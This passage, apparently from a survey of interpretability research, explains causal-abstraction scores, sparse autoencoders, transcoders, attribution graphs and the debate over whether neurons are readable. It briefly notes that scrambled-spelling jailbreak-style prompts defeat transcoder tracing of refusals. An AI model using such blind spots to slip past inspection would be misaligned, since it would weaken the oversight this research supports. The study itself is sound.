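An all-or-nothing test would reject the account of the capped adder because of one pair in 16. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number:

$$\mathbb{S}_{\,i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\big]$$

This formula has three parts that the researcher has to choose. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close the network's translated state is to the account's. $\mathbb{P}$ sets which inputs and interventions count, and how heavily. $\mathbb{S}$ combines the results, for example by averaging them. Each choice can change the score a great deal, even for the capped adder:

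| Comparison | Swapped-in pairs | Combined by | Result for "add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the outputs agree? | All 16 | Average | 93.75% |
| Do the outputs agree? | Only 0s, 1s and 2s | Average | 100% |
| Do the outputs agree? | Only 2s and 3s | Average | 75% |
| Do the outputs agree? | All 16 | Worst case | 0% |
| How far apart are the outputs? | All 16 | Average | 0.0625 |

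Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open on purpose. For safety reasons, someone might need a perfect account of certain inputs and care much less about the rest. Surrogate methods like LIME fit the same formula but intervene only on the inputs.

Grading also raises the philosophical question of which account to prefer. By the strict definition, the capped adder implements capped addition, not ordinary addition. Geiger and colleagues discuss cases like this, in which a simple account almost fits and a more complicated one fits exactly, and they see some reasons to prefer the simple one. It may make better predictions in general, and it allows for mistakes. If the network is doing ordinary addition, then $h$ misrepresents 6 as 5 when the pair is $(3,3)$, which explains the wrong output. If the network is doing capped addition, 5 is the right value for $h$ and the network hasn't made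 a mistake.

Someone debugging the adder needs to know that it was meant to add, while someone predicting its outputs needs to know about the cap. The simple account can serve both if it comes with a note of where it fails.

### Where an account holds

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an account is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed. Their answer is to let different accounts cover different inputs. They measure faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that succeed, and the strength of a hypothesis by the share of inputs that it explains with an account of the intermediate steps. They assign the remaining inputs to a trivial account that is always right but explains nothing, namely that the network somehow gets the total.

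The capped adder shows the trade-off. Its original account is 93.75% accurate across all 64 inputs and 100% accurate across the 60 that don't start with $(3,3)$.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each number stored separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, no single account of a partial sum fitted all the inputs. The best account was that the model had added the first two numbers, perhaps because GPT-2 processes the second number before the third. At layer 7, combinations of accounts explained more inputs than single accounts when the required accuracy was 90% to 100%, but not when it was 80%.

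The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 trained on 64 short logic problems, such as working out "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". When perfect accuracy was required at layer 10, no single account explained more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of accounts explained 75% and another explained 88%.

A combined account can become a list of which inputs follow which route, without explaining why the inputs divide that way. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for an explanation by grouping inputs whose activations can be swapped in both directions with the predicted effect, then training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

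They tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with prompts listing ten people and what each had done ("John fills a cup with beer"), followed by a question about one of them. The account was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of prompts passed the swap test in both directions, but this overall score hid a simple pattern. The account worked for the first three positions and the last, and failed for the six in between. On new prompts, that rule picked out a group in which 90% of swaps had the predicted effect. A classifier that used the model's own features did better, at 98%.

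Li and colleagues' test of the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, is less convincing. They looked for the part of the model's activations that holds a city's main language. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a high score there is weak evidence that the activations hold the language. Li and colleagues conclude that these activations do not faithfully represent language in general.

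### How much confidence a score deserves

Researchers can try all 4,096 swaps in the capped adder, but they can only test a sample of the swaps in a language model. Even for the adder, a researcher who tried 20 random swaps would have a 28% chance of missing the pair $(3,3)$ and reporting a perfect score.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, adds the missing statistics. He treats a fidelity score as an estimate of an average over inputs and interventions, both of which the researcher must specify. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ beforehand, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within

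$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid however often someone checks them. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original mix. One version of the method needs fewer runs when results vary little, and in his experiments it reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 30.

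Asiaee compressed a handwritten-digit recognition network by keeping half of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version matched the original 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, the same version matched only 69% of the time. Two ways of measuring disagreement also gave different fidelities at that level, 67% and 58%, with confidence ranges that did not overlap. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher reports how severe the swaps were.

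He also tested circuits in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the model was given a corrupted prompt, restoring the normal activations of 13 attention heads recovered about 97% of its normal behaviour, and restoring only 3 of them recovered about 96%. Because the gap is so small, it is hard to tell from the recovery score what the other ten heads contribute.

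Asiaee says clearly that his method certifies an estimate but cannot show that the chosen measure captures the real mechanism. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit on intervention experiments in general. For example, an experiment might show that changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often on the prompts tested. It would not show that the researchers had found the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

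## Rebuilding a network from simpler features, and what the rebuild loses

Causal abstraction can test an account of a network, but someone has to think of the account first. That is easy enough for a network that adds three numbers. It is much harder when nobody knows what method to look for, and the neurons give few clues if superposition has packed several features into each of them. Many researchers have therefore trained a second model to untangle the features, and then studied that model. (Others doubt that the neurons ever needed untangling.)

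### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

The usual second model is a sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version in two equations, where $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the network:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

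The first equation encodes the activations. It gives every entry in a large dictionary a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The second equation decodes. Each dictionary entry is a direction, and the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training sets all the $W$'s and $b$'s so as to minimise

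$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the scores multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. This term pushes most scores to zero, so a person has only a few entries to read.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries, $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(0.6,0.8)$. The activations are $(3.2,\,4)$. The sum $5C+0.2A$ rebuilds them exactly, while $5C$ alone gives $(3,4)$, with a squared error of 0.04.

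| Penalty $\lambda$ | Loss for $5C+0.2A$ | Loss for $5C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.54 |

The exact version has the lower loss at the lower penalty, but the shorter version does at the higher one. Someone who reads the shorter version has one entry to interpret and doesn't see the 0.2 of $A$, which might be noise or a faint trace of something the network uses.

The penalty also shrinks the scores it leaves in place. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ highest scores, which gave better reconstructions for the same number of active entries. Choosing $k$ sets the trade-off directly. They also point out that perfect reconstruction from few entries is not the goal, because an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild any activation with a single entry by having one for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything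 from it.

### What the dictionaries missed

The same team trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. In terms of outputs, then, rebuilding one layer cost as much as throwing away 90% of the training. By an older measure the same autoencoder scored 98.2%:

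$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the loss were 12 with zeroed activations, 2.18 for the rebuilt model and 2 for the original, the score would be 98.2%, even though a gap of 0.18 can take a lot of training to close.

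Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the data much better than one that fell to zero. Gao and colleagues suggested that this remaining error might be unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a good deal of structure in it. A linear formula applied to the original activations predicted about half of the error itself and over 90% of its size, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise. Large autoencoders also failed mostly on the same passages as small ones.

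*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the part of the error the formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer features that a bigger dictionary might still learn. New autoencoders trained on this part also did worse than those trained on the predictable part. The autoencoder itself may introduce some of this error, so bigger dictionaries are unlikely to remove all of it.

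These errors also disrupt the network's predictions more than their size suggests. In one language model, replacing the true activations with their reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with a random point equally far away. The training loss penalizes errors in all directions equally, but the network is evidently more sensitive to some directions than others.

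### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network gets from there to the next point. A transcoder does this by taking the input to a block of neurons and predicting the block's output, again with a few active features. In the companion paper to the Dallas study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features can contribute to every later layer as well as their own:

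$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons at layer $\ell$. Substituting these predictions for the outputs of all the neurons gives a replacement model like the one in the Dallas study.

For a small 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats this figure for prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. To filter out boring tokens, the test included only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% is not an average over ordinary text. The figure also does not describe Claude 3.5 Haiku.

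The mismatch arises partly because each layer's input already contains small errors from earlier layers, so the errors compound. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image model. Replacing a few late layers left performance close to the original, but replacing every layer for every part of the image lowered it.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. They add error nodes for whatever the features miss at each token and layer, and they freeze the attention patterns and certain rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The total input to a feature $t$ then becomes a plain sum over the earlier nodes $s$:

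$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A node's contribution through a connection is its activation times the connection's weight, so a node with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt, through features and error nodes, to the possible outputs.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One graph shows how a language model completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their values and their rough sizes. This information reaches the "=" token along parallel paths. On one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for a sum ending in 5. On the others, features for rough sizes activate features for a sum around 92. Together, these features for the sum favour 95.

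The "6 plus 9" feature might look like an unnecessary detour, but neither the transcoder nor the model can detect a sum in one step. A feature's input is one term from the first number plus one from the second. If $p(a,b)$ is the input for $a+b$, it follows that

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3) = p(1,3)+p(2,4)$$

A one-step "sum is 5" feature would need positive values for both $1+4$ and $2+3$. The values for $1+3$ and $2+4$ have the same total, so at least one of them would be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to that sum.

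The researchers checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model, as in the Dallas study. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model then output 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of $9+9$. Suppressing "ends in 9" instead produced 91, not the 92 that $6+6$ would suggest, so adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both results.

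The method suits addition because the computation of interest happens in the neurons. But it freezes attention, so its graphs don't show how the model selects which tokens to take information from. Given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active just after option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

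Such gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is based on their own judgement of the graphs, so it is not comparable with the 50%, which is how often the rebuilt network's output matched the original's before any error correction.

### Error in the reconstruction

The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops there. When the researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike typical training text. Transcoders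 are likely to do worst on such prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use them.

Small errors compound along a path. Suppose error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of two steps between the prompt and the output. The features explain 80% of each step, but a researcher can trace only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report two scores. Completeness measures how much of each step the features explain, and the replacement score measures how much of the influence runs the whole way through features. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches about 0.95 and 0.8 on the same measures for GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

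Circuits built from autoencoder features can depend heavily on error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses an earlier study of such circuits in which removing error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuits that people interpreted scored only 0.21, where 1 means recovering the model's full performance.

A reconstruction with no error could still misrepresent how the original model reaches its answer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders merge repeated steps into early features, so this loop disappears from the graph. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

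*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* traces this problem to the sparsity penalty, which makes the features readable. In a toy network of logical operations whose true steps were known, the penalty favoured rewriting a circuit of several steps as a sum of single steps. The rewritten circuit produced the same outputs but hid the steps the network actually took.

Interventions can expose such differences. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the error-corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). After more layers, they agreed much less. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's nearby effects than for long chains of effects.

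### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and keep the most influential ones. The threshold is roughly the share of total influence they keep. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the cuts had these effects:

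| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, which seems reasonable for a graph that a person can look through in an afternoon. The diagrams in the published case studies are even simpler. The researchers merge similar features by hand, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for an acronym. They also leave out necessary but dull features, such as those for "this is a maths problem".

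They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams account for, so the version most readers see has no fidelity score. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* did score simplified graphs, grouped mostly by software, for two prompts about capitals. The graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

### Vague labels

A graph with no reconstruction error and no pruning could still mislead people if its features were misnamed. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where they can check a name against every possible case, and there Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, confusing a step in the calculation with its result. They describe their labels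 in general as "much too coarse".

Automatic scoring doesn't necessarily catch labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high in an earlier test because it covers every case in which the feature responds, even though it also covers many in which the feature doesn't.

Labels can also group together features that the model uses separately. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. They had been using the label "say 'during'" for a family of more specific features, and larger transcoders split such families further.

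In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to represent "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to represent numerical colour codes. Suppressing it when the model was asked about the code for green produced the code for blue.

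Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each of ten lookalike groups by how likely each feature was to change the model's answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the standard descriptions, Claude scored 0.446, hardly better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and used features chosen for being hard to tell apart, so the descriptions are probably more informative for typical features.

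People sometimes want a coarser description. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged activations over each turn of a conversation before training an autoencoder. An AI judge using the resulting features picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using features of single tokens. But the judge preferred the coarser features as a description of the turn in 77% of comparisons.

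In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) extend the worry about labels, arguing that the person explaining a model often supplies the concepts in such explanations and then mistakes them for the model's own. The two "green" features show how that can happen, and also that an experiment can correct the mistake if someone thinks of the right question.

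### A mechanism that was already known

Most of these checks involve models whose workings nobody knows independently. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a task that others had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

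Goodfire's transcoder had about 590,000 features, with 79 active on average, and matched the model on 59% of tokens. It identified relevant features without the careful experiments of the earlier study, but the resulting explanation was messier. The feature that contributed most to the output "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, so it looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One influential feature even favoured small numbers.

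This suggests that a sparse dictionary can break one general rule into many special cases. The evidence is limited because the researchers selected features using a single prompt and measured each feature's effect on its own. They think combining several prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

### Splitting the weights instead

Some laboratories have since changed their priorities, but work on these methods continues. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups re-implemented attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change by splitting up the network's weights themselves. They object that a transcoder computes differently from the network, which makes it hard to connect the transcoder's features to the weights that perform the computation.

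A layer's weights form a table of numbers, or matrix, and the method writes it as a sum of very simple matrices. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece adds the two inputs and sends the total to both outputs. The second piece doubles the second input and sends the result to the second output. When the second input is zero, the second piece contributes nothing to the output, so an explanation of that case can leave it out without error.

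The method trains simple pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It also tests whether the remaining pieces are unnecessary for that input. Deleting them all at once is too weak a test, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing while removing one changes the output. The method therefore searches for the combination of full and partial deletions that changes the output most, and trains the pieces to keep that change small. This requires the pieces to stay faithful under interventions, which an ordinary transcoder's loss does not.

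Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. With standard training, it gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as those of the transcoders and less prone to splitting into narrow variants. The method also worked on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several heads. The researchers understood some pieces well enough to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

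The sum is exact partly because leftover pieces, like error nodes, contain whatever the simple pieces miss, although training keeps these leftovers small. An explanation that uses only a few pieces for each input is still approximate, and the pieces still need labels. In announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about, but Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many weights as the model they decomposed.

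## The view that the network's own neurons are the right level

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they think a network's neurons are too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rests on a misreading of the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects by co-authoring *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

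If he is right, a substitute model adds error without any benefit, and the autoencoder that made GPT-4's predictions so much worse was untangling something that didn't need it. The network already computes each neuron's activation, so nobody has to reconstruct it. An explanation based on neurons can still be wrong, but the errors come from bad labels and from whatever the researcher leaves out.

### The cat-and-car neuron

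Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, its account of his essay, that pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. A vague enough shape would fit almost any set of pictures, so the flames and fireboat jets are stronger evidence for his view than the cats and cars, because no theory about animals or vehicles would explain them.

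雷峰网 also explains how the old tools misled people. Researchers used to generate the image that activated a neuron most. Because the training data contained many cats and dogs, these images picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detected. Cammarata's newer method keeps the generated image close to the activations that real photographs produce, and he also looks at what suppresses the neuron most.

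*Zoom In* gave a second example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The paper interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" across neurons that it mostly used for dogs. But stored information is only useful if something retrieves it, so a later neuron should combine those dog neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that none does. He now thinks the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which helps the network recognise cars as well as dogs. He knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and later recovers it. This removes an influential example, though it doesn't refute superposition in general, which researchers have produced in small artificial networks.

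### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who watches the neuron develop, even though the combination might seem arbitrary in the finished neuron.

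Superposition instead predicts that knowing one of a neuron's features is almost no help in guessing the others, because the network could have paired up features in many other ways.

Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch, according to 雷峰网. Signals had no way around that layer, so superposition should have left its neurons a jumble. Instead, all ten stayed readable and became broader. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. When he trained a sparse autoencoder to untangle the neurons, its features responded to a several times wider range of things than the neurons did.

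This is good evidence about that layer, but it is a fairly easy test, because superposition is supposed to work for features that rarely occur together, and almost every photograph contains several curves.

A reader also can't tell from a neuron's activation alone which of its two meanings applies, even if they share the neuron for a good reason. If the "do it yourself" neuron is active, the text might contain that phrase or only the letters "iy". Cammarata calls a neuron "clean" when its uses belong together, which is a weaker condition than having only one use.

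### Counting the readable neurons

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using improvements that others had since developed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single car neuron where a larger model has several for different kinds of car.

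The retrained network is a different network, so its clean last layer doesn't make the original's any easier to read. But it does suggest that tangled neurons are a fixable fault of some architectures. The original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it, although he says that even its least readable neurons had expanded to cover neighbouring features.

Counting neurons in a language model takes one more definition. A neuron in many recent models computes

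$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w$ to the running total that later layers read. Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$, $u$ and $w$ are lists of weights. SiLU is a smoothed version of "replace anything negative with zero", so the term with $g$ acts as a gate that turns the neuron on or off. The term with $u$ can be positive or negative. One neuron can therefore push the output in two opposite directions, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole".

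In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the change.

These percentages depend on an abstraction that leaves out weak activations. One neuron in the audit is strongly active on text about the Titanic and weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. The label "Titanic" covers only the strong activations, so it can mislead someone into taking a weak activation as a sign that the text mentions the Titanic. Cammarata says that the number of jobs per neuron depends heavily on how weak an activation he counts, and that including weaker ones mostly adds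 related jobs. When he looked more closely at small sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

A neuron's weak activations can add up to more than its strong ones. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on one token in 100. Averaged over all tokens, the strong activations contribute 0.001 and the weak ones 0.005, so a label based on the strong ones describes only a sixth of the neuron's total activity. Whether the weak activations matter depends on how the network uses them.

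### Switching off the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire tested this directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few expert blocks in every layer. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, that rise would have lowered the typical probability given to the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

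So the weak activations matter little on average, at least for outputs, but that average is taken over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, the LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. An activation that makes no difference on ordinary text could still matter on a rare prompt, and the effect would barely change the average loss.

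Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron when it is strongly active, and which later parts use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

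AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since few random passages have anything to do with Colorado.
- A model predicted the neuron's activations token by token from the description. Putting these predictions in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test covered only passages where the neuron is highly active.
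- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The last result is hard to explain unless a neuron's description captures much of what causes its extreme activations. It is weaker evidence about moderate activations, which the descriptions mostly leave out.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found something similar by looking at neurons' outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the output "John" more likely. An automatic description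 of when the neuron is active never mentioned John, so it missed what the two uses have in common.

### Longer accounts for larger models

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured, in 23 open models, the share of neurons needed per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

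The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
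| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For a fixed level of fidelity to the model's outputs, the account of a single token gets longer as models grow, though more slowly than the models do. Someone who read one neuron label per second would need about 4 hours for a token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 79 hours for one in the largest. If Kimi K3 needed the same 7.8% of its active expert neurons as Goodfire's model, the list for one token would have about 350,000 entries.

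Part of the rise may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of a model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the limit is stricter for them in absolute terms.

The post's title also overstates its results, because the study counted neurons without testing whether anyone could label them. A large model could need 286,000 neurons for a token, and each of those neurons could still have a sensible label. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

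The group found reasons to be careful with Goodfire's numbers. In each layer, Goodfire had left untouched one expert that runs on every token. If those experts' neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12% at the same loss.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own grouping did. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

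Someone with a narrow question may need far fewer than 286,000 neurons. Most of the neurons that keep the loss low on a token could be irrelevant to, say, the step from Dallas to Texas. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. That result supports Cammarata on an important point, because researchers can look for the circuit behind one behaviour without first training a dictionary.

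### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Several researchers thought the reaction to Cammarata's essay was out of proportion. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

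Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Two layers of 10,000 neurons have 20,000 neurons to label but 100 million possible pairings between the layers, and the network's behavior depends on how the neurons combine. Like attribution graphs, a list of neuron labels also leaves out attention.

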